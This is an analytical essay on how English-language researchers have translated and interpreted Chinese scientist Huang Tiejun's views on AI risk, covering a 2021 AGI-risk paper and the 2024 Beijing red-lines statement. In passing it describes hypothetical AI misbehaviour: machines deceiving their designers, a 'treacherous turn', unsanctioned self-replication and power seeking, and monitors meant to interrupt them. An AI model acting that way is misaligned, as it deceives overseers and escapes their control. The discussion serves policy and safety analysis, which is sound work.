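# How Western analysts have read Huang Tiejun's views on AI safety

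## Who Huang Tiejun is and who writes about him in English

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军, born November 1970) is a Chinese computer scientist, a professor at Peking University and the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed non-profit research institute. Since at least 2015 he has written and spoken, mostly in Chinese, about the risks of machines more capable than people. English-speaking readers know this work through a fairly small group of translators, researchers and newsletter writers, who translated selected statements and drew conclusions about his position.

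### Career and posts

Huang studied images before he turned to advanced AI. He took his first two degrees in Wuhan and a doctorate in pattern recognition in 1998, worked for eight years at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and joined Peking University in June 2007, according to his faculty page, Peking University's *Huang, Tiejun*. He became known there for his work on video coding, the compression of video for storage and transmission, and especially for his work on surveillance video. A fixed camera films much the same scene all day, so an encoder that builds a model of the background can predict most of each frame from it and use its data for whatever moves. The university says this method compresses surveillance footage twice as much as generic standards do. Huang also worked on standards committees for years, and in 2002 he became general secretary of China's audio and video coding group.

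Huang also works on brain-inspired computing, which models hardware and software on nervous systems. The laboratory he leads at Peking University develops a "spike camera" that captures 40,000 frames per second. It also works on spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses much as neurons do.

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 with Huang as its first dean. Deng (2018), the university's news writer, recorded in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* that the minister of science and technology and the mayor of Beijing attended, and that the city and Haidian district direct and support the institute. English sources translate Huang's old title, *yuanzhang* (院长), variously as dean, director or president. *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, an entry in the unofficial online directory labindex, dates Wang's succession to February 2024. By that June, the technology news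 site Synced (2024) was describing Huang as chairman and Wang as president, and both men held the same posts when the institute's annual conference opened in June 2026. *Tiejun Huang*, his laboratory biography at Peking University, still lists him as dean.

Huang told the *Beijing News* in 2025 that the institute's job was "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", according to the English summary his laboratory posted (Peking University, *Huang Tiejun*, 2025). In practice that has meant building large models, giving them away and training people. BAAI's press release on Barchart (2026) reports more than 200 open-source models, over a billion downloads and several start-ups that began inside the institute. Admirers have compared the institute to Whampoa, the military academy of the 1920s that trained many of China's later commanders.

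In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 Logogram essay, Karson Elmgren, an American researcher on Chinese AI, discusses why the opinions of scientists like Huang might matter to policy. He argues that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi Jinping. Scholars and technical experts supply ideas and framings that officials later use, and companies face pressure from the party-state but still make some decisions themselves. The public commentary of leading scientists can therefore give clues to what may happen next.

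Some history supports him. In a study of the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese policy figures set up as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, traced Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. So scientists' concern can lead to the creation of an institution, given most of a decade and some well-placed allies. But this is far from proof that any particular official acted on something Huang said.

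### The English-language readers

Concordia AI, formerly Concordia Consulting, translates Chinese writing on AI risk and publishes the report series *State of AI Safety in China*. It is an independent organisation in Beijing, and its staff are hardly outsiders to China. "Western" here therefore describes analysts who write about Huang for an English-language audience, wherever they live.

Kwan Yee Ng, then Concordia's senior programme manager, described the argument Concordia had to answer on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). After the launch of ChatGPT, she said, some influential voices had described AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. This raised the question of how much China cares and whether it will act. Anyone trying to answer that question would look for prominent Chinese scientists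 who worry publicly about AI. That affects which passages get translated, though it does not count against the translations themselves.

The Safe AI Forum, whose aim is more practical, runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and foreign scientists work out joint statements. It held the March 2024 round in Beijing with BAAI, and FAR.AI, an American AI safety research non-profit, published an account of the meeting. Both organisations treat Huang as a participant and signatory, and they wanted him to agree to a joint statement.

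Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist now at George Washington University, started with a broader interest. His *ChinAI Newsletter* translates work from a surge of Chinese writing on AI, which he says sheds light on topics from national strategy to the character of individual companies and thinkers. Think-tank researchers usually study the Chinese AI community as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), for instance, described a significant shift over two years in how that community views and discusses AI safety. Researchers doing this kind of work treat one man's remarks as evidence of a trend, and have less reason to ask whether they fit with his other remarks.

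These people know one another's work and sometimes share it. ChinaFile lists Emmie Hine as a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, an affiliate of Concordia AI, and the writer of a fortnightly bulletin on Chinese AI governance. When two English accounts of a Chinese scientist agree, it is worth checking whether they are independent of each other.

Elmgren was a late arrival among these readers and is the only one to attempt a critical portrait of Huang as a thinker. He signs his newsletter "Karson", but *Logogram*, its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, gives his full name. His employer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes him in *Karson Elmgren* as a senior researcher focused on China, with a degree in Chinese and earlier jobs at RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and OpenAI. He reads Party documents in the original. In *Introducing Logogram*,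 he wrote that machine translation is excellent but leaves too much to chance where the exact choice of word matters.

### A dispatch from 2019

The earliest of these accounts to feature Huang has almost nothing to do with the dangers of AI. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), issue 73 of the newsletter, carried notes by an anonymous contributor who had attended BAAI's first global conference. About 1,500 people came, among them a vice minister of science and technology and a vice mayor of Beijing. The contributor translated parts of their speeches, along with Huang's report on the institute's first year and a talk by Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen. (Gao and Huang would both put their names to a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle the whole range of intellectual tasks.)

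The dispatch presents Huang as an administrator recruiting AI scholars. BAAI planned to identify 300 over three years and fund them at about $71,000 a year. Huang wanted scholars younger than the youngest chosen so far. He told the audience that Turing and Gödel had made their groundbreaking contributions at 24, and that he hoped more young students would take the lead in Chinese AI.

Ding was not impressed, according to his own comments. Huang had said that BAAI released the world's largest dataset for object detection, the task of finding and labelling things in a picture. Ding looked up the paper and found that its supervising author was the chief scientist of Megvii, a computer vision company, and that BAAI was listed in the acknowledgements beside two established state funding schemes. He also could not see what BAAI would add to the ten joint laboratories it was planning with industry,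 since Megvii or the retailer JD could just as easily work with a university. His self-described cynical take was that BAAI's contribution was "PR-based, let the bureaucrats believe they are doing cool AI things". He found the Peng Cheng Lab more interesting because it gave researchers access to computing power.

Ding made an exception for BAAI's work on AI ethics and safety. He wrote that he was not denying it was good, and he pointed to an earlier issue on the ethics principles that the institute had published. This faint praise is for the institute, and nothing in the later issue connects Huang himself with safety, although Huang had already published an article on machines that might surpass the human brain. Ding's judgement also looks odd now, because BAAI went on to build some of China's first large language models, while Elmgren, writing seven years later, finds that it has not been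 a major producer of safety research.

### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全), which Huang uses on this subject, covers both "safety", meaning protection against unintended harm, and "security", meaning protection against someone who intends harm. Translators into English have to choose between the two, and they choose differently. The organisers of the March 2024 meeting in Beijing called it in English a dialogue on AI safety. Tsinghua University's own English report, Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), calls it the "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue". (The same report translates BAAI's Chinese name, Zhiyuan, as "Institute of Wisdom", so an English reader could miss that Huang's institute had any part in the meeting.) The translated title of the 2021 paper also uses "security risks", though much of the paper is about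 what English-speaking researchers would call safety, such as systems that nobody can interpret or control.

A bigger problem is that a correctly translated word can still mean something different in Chinese. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, warned about this in 2025. He was responding to a growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese and foreign views on AI safety were converging. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had found "strong similarity" between the two communities in a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had written that China cares about the same safety risks.

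Colville compared the pledge with a technical standard that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, with input from ten of the signatories. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 risks. Some of these risks would be familiar anywhere, but the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave a stock answer about the government's efforts to preserve traditional culture. A company that promises *anquan* may be promising this kind of political control over its models' output.

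The evidence concerns products that companies must register with the regulator, and it most weakens arguments that rest on the word "safety" alone in a pledge or policy document. It matters less when a speaker says what he fears. When Huang talks about machines that learn faster than people and may escape their control, the context shows which sense he means. But this doesn't show that he, or any other head of a state-backed institute, rejects the political sense. The same people can work with both meanings. Colville notes that two scientists who contributed to the standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and his colleague Matt Sheehan.

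### Whether public statements show private belief

Some American analysts doubt that China has a discussion of AI risk to translate. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank in Washington, testified on 25 June 2025 at *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP on why the United States must lead in AI. A congressman asked him whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely," Mahnken replied. He worried that Americans would get stuck worrying about everything that might happen, and said he suspected, without giving evidence, that China was having "no parallel conversation" about the risks.

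Elmgren quotes the remark in a footnote as an example of what people who do not read Chinese tend to assume, and calls the assumption "quite silly". He is plainly right that the conversation exists. Huang's 2015 article and the 2021 paper show that it began well before Western governments took an interest. It is harder to tell whether the participants mean what they say, and Logogram has the most careful treatment of that question by any of Huang's English-language readers.

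Elmgren grants that savvy people in China generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that a prominent figure will sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the top leadership has not yet settled on a view, experts have considerable leeway to comment on their own fields, and what they choose to talk about is "some indication of what they are truly thinking". He also thinks it plausible that some of them take up AI safety largely to gain standing as members of a global class of far-sighted technologists. He suspects this most of experts whose interest is recent and whose ideas lack substance. Huang was writing about superhuman machines seven years before ChatGPT, though Elmgren finds his ideas fuzzy in the details.

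Elmgren thinks it quite unlikely that the statements are meant to persuade foreigners that China is being careful when it is not. Most of his sources are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches that were given to exclusively Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad. If the statements were meant to deceive foreigners, they were poorly suited to it, and their main effect was to shape opinion in China.

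This is a good argument about the talks, but it does not cover everything that carries Huang's name. The March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the statement from the Beijing dialogue a year later, were written for an international public. A Chinese audience also does not guarantee candour. An institute directed by city and district governments has its own reasons to want its chairman to sound far-sighted, at home as much as abroad.

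*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, an AI Frontiers study of more than 60 mainland media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI, gives some idea of where the political limits lie. The Chinese writers summarised the safety arguments credibly and with urgency, but often left out the passages on rivalry with the United States or on Party control. If Huang works within similar limits, his remarks on runaway machines are fairly good evidence of what he thinks about them, but little can be inferred from any silence about the Party's own uses of AI.

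## The 2021 paper on AGI risk and how it was translated and quoted

In June 2021 the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a seven-page paper with seven authors, including Huang. It describes where the dangers of AGI come from, how to assess them and what researchers might do about them. A full English version followed, and English-language analysts have since used it in quite different ways.

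### What the authors argue

Liu and colleagues define AGI as a single system that can carry out many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a new system for each. They add that the concept emphasises consciousness, values and a worldview. They trace AGI's risks to three sources.

The first source of risk the paper describes is that nobody can explain how the models reach their results. If a brain-inspired computer diagnoses a patient and doctors cannot tell which factors it used, they can judge its reliability only by statistics. The second is that algorithms and hardware are unreliable. A European rocket launch failed because a number had more digits than the hardware supported. Hackers will also probably attack AGI once people use it widely. The third is "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control. An AGI might design its own rules of evolution much better than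 its makers could, and improve itself repeatedly until they no longer understand it.

The paper proposes assessing these risks by capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, it borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of a landscape where high ground stands for tasks that are hard for computers and a rising sea for what they can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design, because computers will then take over the research. On motivation, the authors see no need to worry about an AI that is weak and under control, but once it surpasses people in every ability and is conscious, nobody can be sure that it will still obey. On behaviour, the paper compares people and AGI to a principal and an agent, meaning someone who delegates work and someone who does it with aims of their own. An AGI can form its own strategy, so good behaviour in early tests is weak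 evidence of how it will behave later.

Among the technical remedies, the authors imagine a system in which one network holds values and another chooses actions. They admit that the value network's reasoning would be very hard to restrict, so they would put explicit rules on the action network and check every action. A monitor would also follow the machine's actions over time and interrupt it if they departed from acceptable values. Other proposals are more routine, such as common standards for models, training methods and datasets, more international cooperation and more training for Chinese specialists.

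The authors then turn to the machine's motives and list four ways of choosing them:

- Direct specification means writing down the rules or the goals. The authors doubt that anyone could write rules for every situation and get them right first time. Goals can also go wrong: a machine told to keep people smiling could make them happy or just stimulate their facial muscles.
- Domesticity means giving the machine modest aims, so that it limits its own activity.
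- Augmentation starts from an agent whose motives are already good and makes it more intelligent. Its motives may change along the way.
- Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure by which the machine itself works out the standards it should follow.

All four methods come from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Liu and colleagues cite here. *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's guide to the book's ninth chapter, includes the same methods and also uses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as an example of direct specification. Bostrom also influenced a comparison that Liu and colleagues make without mentioning him. They compare control to a principal-agent problem, as he did in that chapter, according to a summary published by IEET, a technology ethics think tank.

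The 2021 paper says that China lags behind the international frontier on AGI safety, and that its academics and companies concentrate on developing AI. The Chinese text says they "seldom" pay attention to AGI safety (很少关注). The English version is milder, saying they pay "less" attention.

The paper was meant for people who make or advise on policy. The Academy of Engineering funded it through a consulting project on a development strategy for new-generation AI. The project's title pairs *anquan*, the word for both safety and security, with *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), a stock phrase for technology that China controls without depending on foreign suppliers. The paper therefore presented worries about runaway machines to Chinese policy readers as part of a project that was also about national self-reliance. None of the English-language readers discussed below mentions this.

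### The English version

At least five people worked on the translation. The acknowledgement thanks Brian Tse, the founding director of Concordia, and singles out Cynthia Chen, Yawen Duan, Kwan Yee Ng and Julia Chen. Tse was also a founding member of a cooperation network at BAAI, the institute Huang then led. The translators therefore had some connection with Huang, a co-author of the paper, and Concordia had an interest in showing that Chinese scientists worried about AGI.

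The translators were careful and explained their choices in notes. They rendered *anquan* as "security" every time, because choosing between "safety" and "security" in each sentence would have involved too much subjective judgement. This is consistent but makes some passages about machines escaping human control sound as if they were about hackers. In another note, they warn that the paper's "value network" concerns moral values and is different from the value network in reinforcement learning, a method of training systems by reward.

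The term "AGI" is a harder case because the Chinese title uses *qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能), literally "strong AI". Liu and colleagues put "AGI" in brackets after it, and the journal's English title and abstract use "artificial general intelligence", so the translators were right to use it too. But philosophers have long used "strong AI" for the idea that a machine could really have a mind, while "AGI" usually refers only to the range of things a system can do. Liu and colleagues mean both. An English reader who expects a paper about capability may be surprised by how much it discusses consciousness, which a reader of the Chinese title would expect.

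### Ng's 2022 talk

Ng, then a research analyst at Concordia, used the paper in a talk at a Stanford Existential Risks Initiative conference in February 2022. The talk was about growing Chinese interest in alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. She later posted the passage online for someone who had asked about Mandarin teaching material on AGI safety.

Ng introduced the paper as the work of Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists from a committee that advises on national AI policy. She said they and their colleagues had summarised possible approaches to alignment from Bostrom's book and cited other well-known Western works. She noted their admission about China and their advice to study international discussions of AGI policy. She also reported that in 2021 Huang and BAAI's chairperson had endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*,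 a book on alignment by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

This account of the contents is accurate, and Ng is the only English-language reader here to point out that the paper was summarising Bostrom. She also cautioned that, despite such high-profile support, many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability, and fewer on how to specify a machine's goals.

Ng's description of the authors is less exact. Huang and Gao are listed sixth and seventh, but Ng named them first and referred to the other five only as "colleagues". She had a good reason, since her audience wanted to know whether anyone influential in China cared about AGI risk. But her wording makes the paper sound like a statement by two government advisers, when their junior colleagues may have done most of the work.

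Some evidence supports her view that the paper mattered to policy. AI Frontiers cites research by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, which suggests that Chinese academics study foreign debates about AI and draw on them when helping to shape regulations. The paper, a summary of Bostrom funded by the Academy of Engineering, fits that description well, but it is not known whether any official used it. Huang's endorsement of Russell's book may be better evidence of his own opinion, though still slight, because he gave it in his own name.

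### One sentence quoted alone

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries to see how experts describe the dangers of advanced AI. For China, they started with the keyword *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), "general AI", and found further terms from there. They favoured senior academics, officials and people likely to advise officials. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks were. They called their method subjective.

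Wasil and Durgin's first Chinese quotation comes from the 2021 paper's conclusion: if AI evolves to a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They credit it to scientists at Peking University's computer science department. Their reference list gives the first author as "Yuqing", which is Liu's given name, drops the word "General" from the title and links to the English version. Their first search keyword would not have led them to the Chinese text, which uses "strong AI" throughout. They also left out that two of the paper's authors advised the government, which Ng had put first, although they were looking for government advisers.

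The quotation is accurate and keeps the condition. The paper predicts catastrophe only if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability once AI systems can design better ones. The word "default" limits the claim further, to what happens if nobody acts to prevent it. The Chinese wording is even stronger than the English because it expresses certainty twice, describing the default outcome as "necessarily" (必然) a "certain" catastrophe (确定性灾难).

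The 2021 paper took the idea from Bostrom but left out his caution. Bostrom's eighth chapter is titled with a question, "Is the default outcome doom?" *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), which reconstructs the book's central argument, gives the thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. The conclusion of the 2021 paper has no citations, so someone who finds the sentence there cannot tell that it repeats a foreign philosopher's argument more confidently than he made it.

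But in the next two sentences, Liu and colleagues write that humanity should look for countermeasures and avoid the default ending, then design "a controlled intelligence explosion" and set it up so that people get the results they want and the consequences stay acceptable. This idea is also Bostrom's. When the book came out, the Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised his hope that people could "engineer initial conditions" to make an explosion survivable and achieve "a controlled detonation". The Chinese text uses the same phrase, "initial conditions" (初始条件), but the translators wrote "initial foundations", which hides the connection.

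The authors thought people should prepare for an intelligence explosion and try to steer it, but anyone who sees only the sentence that Wasil and Durgin quote could reasonably think the authors opposed AGI. They don't explain how anyone would control the explosion, and some readers may find this plan at least as alarming as the warning.

The omission also affects Wasil and Durgin's larger conclusion that experts in the two countries seem to share an understanding of some concrete dangers. Their first example of what top Chinese scientists discuss is "intelligence explosions", but of the Chinese statements they quote, only the one from the 2021 paper mentions an intelligence explosion. That statement is weak evidence of a shared understanding, because the Chinese authors were repeating a book that many Western researchers had also read, but it does show that the idea had reached senior scientists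 in Beijing by 2021.

Wasil and Durgin were more careful about political content. They quote Chinese standards that treat violations of "core socialist values" as a security risk, and list this as a difference between the two countries. This partly addresses a warning that Alex Colville of the China Media Project later gave in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), that similar words can hide different aims.

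### Elmgren's charge of confusion

Elmgren's 2026 essay in Logogram is the only one of the three readings that assesses the paper's ideas. He calls it one of the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers. He also sees a rough match between its three sources of risk and three categories that Western researchers had already proposed: assurance (whether people can understand and check a system), robustness (whether it keeps working in unexpected conditions) and specification (whether its goals are the ones its designers meant). The first two fit well. "Consciousness" matches specification less closely, since that part of the paper is mostly about self-improvement and autonomy. The paper discusses specification later, with the machine that makes people smile.

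Elmgren is much less impressed by the details. He finds the paper "rather meandering" and perhaps conceptually confused, and gives two main examples.

The paper names consciousness as a source of danger, but it also recommends research on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly so that AGI can develop consciousness like a human's. Elmgren suggests that the word means something different each time. In the recommendation, it may mean whatever lets people learn quickly from few examples. Elsewhere, it seems to cover a machine's awareness of its situation and its ability to scheme against people.

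The Chinese text supports him. Liu and colleagues use the same term, *zizhu yishi* (自主意识), for the danger and for the research goal. They put the goal in quotation marks, perhaps to show that they mean it loosely, and the translators dropped the marks. The marks make the usage only a little clearer, because the paper never explains how the two meanings differ. Liu and colleagues also added the condition that the AI be conscious, which isn't part of Bostrom's "treacherous turn", where an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win.

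Elmgren's other example concerns evolutionary algorithms, which generate candidate rules at random and keep those that score best. The authors propose them as a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values, then introduce reinforcement learning. In the next paragraph, they write that reproducing the process behind human values would be extremely difficult and would work only with whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain. Elmgren sees this as a sudden reversal.

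The authors have a better defence here. *Superintelligence 20*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's twelfth chapter, lists ways of giving a machine values, including writing them out by hand, selecting them by artificial evolution, training by reward and having the machine acquire them as people do. The paper covers the same options in the same order. Its authors rule out a complete table of instructions, mention evolutionary algorithms, and then discuss reinforcement learning and how humans accumulate values. The difficulty in the last paragraph therefore probably applies to copying human development, not to evolutionary algorithms.

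The 2021 paper makes this hard to see because it omits Bostrom's labels, doesn't cite him for the first three options, and joins the two paragraphs with "however". The translators then made the contradiction look worse by dropping a qualification. In the Chinese, evolutionary algorithms "may be one of the feasible routes" (可能是……可行途径之一), which is what someone working through a list would write. The English calls them "a feasible route", which sounds like a recommendation.

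So part of the confusion arises because the paper compresses another writer's catalogue into a few paragraphs. The authors may also have worked quickly. According to the journal's page for *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), the editors received the paper on 7 April and a revised version on 25 April. But Elmgren's broader complaint, that the section on values does not feel like a serious attempt to propose research, still holds, because the section lists someone else's options without choosing among them.

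### How much of the paper is Huang's

In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the senior researchers who supervised it tend to be listed last. Huang is sixth of seven, which suggests that he supervised. Readers can fairly infer that he approved the paper and thought its subject important. It is harder to justify attributing every sentence to him or using the paper's muddled passages to judge how clearly he thinks.

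Huang wrote or co-wrote four of the 23 works in the paper's reference list. Two are about brain-like computers, his own field, and Liu and colleagues cite them when describing such machines as a possible physical basis for AGI. They cite his 2015 newspaper article on building a "super brain" for the claim that human values could be reproduced only by whole-brain emulation. That claim appears in the paragraph Elmgren found abrupt, so Huang's ideas may have contributed to it. His influence on the safety material is harder to see, because most of it comes from Bostrom and nothing in the paper shows which of the seven authors summarised him.

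The other work is a 2018 article by Huang on strong AI. The paper's introduction cites it for one side of a dispute among Chinese scientists, the view that humanity cannot be content with weak AI and that nobody can stop the evolution of intelligence. On the other side, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University thought that current methods were flawed and real AI was still far away, and the mathematician Xu Zongben expected it to take decades. Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher, wrote that mainstream academics were not aiming for AGI, and advised against actively pursuing it because of the dangers.

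Ng, Wasil and Durgin do not mention this passage, and neither does Elmgren, although it is the paper's clearest statement of what Huang himself believed. It fits well with the plan for a controlled intelligence explosion but is harder to reconcile with the open letter he signed two years later, which asked AI developers to pause.

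## The 2024 Beijing statement and surveys of Chinese expert opinion

A year after the pause letter, Huang signed another international statement on the dangers of AI, this time as chairman of the institute that co-hosted the meeting. Three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, also signed it. English-language journalists and researchers wrote a lot about the statement and about Chinese experts' views on AI risk, but most mentioned Huang only in passing or not at all.

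### The meeting and its red lines

IDAIS-Beijing, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted it with BAAI. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants compared research plans and possible forms of regulation on the first day, and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI. FAR.AI reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but it did not name them, and as an organiser it had an interest in reporting a warm reception.

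The statement sets out five red lines. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) gives the wording of each:

- Replication and improvement: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
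- Weapons: no system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

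The signatories also proposed ways to enforce these limits, which Concordia summarised in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #13*. Governments would require developers to register training runs above a certain size, researchers would develop tests for each danger, and more than a third of spending on AI research and development would go to safety. None of these measures would forbid work on AGI.

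FAR.AI's announcement of the meeting lists Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, straight after the three Turing Award winners. The dialogues' own website, IDAIS, has an almost identical paragraph, but it has "and more" in place of the two BAAI chairmen's names and omits BAAI's role as host. The same page still includes Huang's photograph and position among the signatories. There is no public explanation for the difference, which may only be a cut for length.

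### Whom the press named

The *Financial Times* obtained the statement and reported on it about a week after the meeting. Today in the Markets' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* reproduces the newspaper's story. Trade outlets then covered the statement, including DailyAI and Silicon UK, in *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024).

| Account | Participants named | Participant quoted | Huang | BAAI |
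|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's announcement | Bengio, Yao, Hinton, Zhang Hongjiang, Huang, Xue Lan, Hadfield | Bengio | Named as current chairman | Named as co-host |
| *Financial Times*, via Today in the Markets | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao | Bengio | Absent | Absent |
| Silicon UK | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao, Ord | Ord | Absent | Absent |
| DailyAI | Bengio, Hinton, Yao | Bengio | Absent | Absent |

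These three press reports probably didn't choose independently which scientists to name. Silicon UK named the same four as the *Financial Times*, in the same order, and quoted several red lines with the same cuts. It added the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had found "remarkable agreement" at the meeting. DailyAI used the *Financial Times*'s phrase "one of China's most prominent computer scientists" to introduce Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. If the trade reporters worked from the *Financial Times* story, most of this coverage reflects one journalist's choice of names.

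Yao is the only Chinese signatory named in any of the three. None mentions that 12 other people from Chinese institutions signed, or that a Chinese institute, BAAI, helped host the event. The *Financial Times* took the presence of government officials as "a signal of tacit official endorsement". BAAI is state-backed and its chairman signed, so its role bears directly on that claim as well as on Huang's reputation.

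### What Huang's signature can show

IDAIS lists 25 signatories of the Beijing statement, one more than Concordia counted at the time. Three are from BAAI: Huang, Zhang Hongjiang and Wang Zhongyuan, who had just succeeded Huang as head of the institute. Of the 13 signatories from Chinese institutions, eight also signed a statement at the Oxford (October 2023) or Venice (September 2024) meeting. Huang is one of the five who signed only in Beijing. The other four came from business: the heads of Zhipu AI and RealAI, ByteDance's head of research and the investor Edward Tian.

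There is too little information about the two later meetings to extend this comparison. For Shanghai in July 2025, the site tags only Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, although its account of the meeting lists Hinton, Yao and Russell among the attendees. It has no tags for London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, along with "numerous other" researchers. Huang did not sign at Oxford or Venice, and these sources don't show whether he signed at Shanghai or London.

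Huang's absence from Oxford and Venice is weak evidence of BAAI's attitude, because the institute stayed involved: Zhang signed at both and Wang signed at Venice. It also doesn't show that Huang had lost interest, since he may have left foreign meetings to colleagues, or the organisers may not have invited him.

Huang's signature shows that he was willing to attach his name and post publicly to a warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". This has some significance because he headed a state-backed institute in Beijing. But he was also one of the hosts, so refusing to sign would have been awkward.

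It is harder to say whether Huang agreed with every part of the text, because people can accept a joint statement while preferring something much weaker or stronger. Two of his fellow signatories, Zhang Hongjiang and Zhang Ya-Qin, both signed statements calling for at least a third of AI research spending to go to safety. Speaking for himself later that month, Zhang Hongjiang asked for 10 or 15 per cent. Concordia AI pointed out that both men's personal proposals fell short of what they had signed.

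The statement's first red line forbids an AI to improve itself or build a better successor "without explicit human approval and assistance", so it permits self-improvement that has both. Whether the "controlled intelligence explosion" in the 2021 paper Huang had put his name to would cross that line depends on how closely people supervise each step, which neither text specifies. An analyst who treats Huang's signature on the statement as proof that he opposes self-improving AI is going further than the wording supports.

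The statement also says that keeping AI systems from crossing the lines "is possible", given better governance and technical methods. Nine months earlier, Huang had told an audience at BAAI's annual conference that people knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. His signature doesn't show whether he had become more hopeful or had let a confident sentence pass in a text that many people wrote.

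### Concordia's reports and newsletter

*AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of Concordia's newsletter, from the summer of 2023, covers that conference talk in one sentence near the end, under the heading "Concordia AI's Recent Work". It says Huang discussed how hard it would be for humans to control an entity that had surpassed their intelligence. Concordia had co-hosted the forum where he spoke, and listed his remarks among several highlights, beside talks by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton, to show what kind of speakers the forum had attracted.

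Concordia treated Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, very differently in the same issue, giving him a section of his own with background and a paragraph on implications. In a speech mostly about the benefits of large models, Li had briefly called for people to avoid losing control of advanced AI. Concordia highlighted this because, to its knowledge, no head of a major Chinese technology company had said it in public before. Huang's remarks were more directly about control, but they were not a first of this kind, and he did not run a company whose behaviour might change.

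Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, gave the first *State of AI Safety in China* report, published on 23 October 2023, to other attendees at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. Concordia also briefed Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution on it. The report's executive summary describes Chinese experts as a group and names no individual scientist. It dates the first worries among leading experts to "as early as 2016", a year after Huang's article on building a "super brain". Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based English-language news site, covered the report and asked Jeffrey Ding for comment. Ding had also recommended the report in ChinAI, so readers who saw its findings in the report, Sixth Tone and ChinAI were still hearing from a small group of people.

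The Spring 2024 edition, by Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Tse, does not name Huang in its 107 slides. Its closest reference to him is on a slide about the Beijing dialogue, in the section on expert views. The slide presents the meeting as evidence that influential Chinese and Western experts agree on safety measures. It lists as "key signatories" Fu Ying, the governance scholar Xue Lan, the two men from Zhipu AI and ByteDance, and "BAAI leadership", a phrase also used in newsletter issue 13. In both, Concordia was more interested in the institute's support for the statement than in the individual views of BAAI's three signatories.

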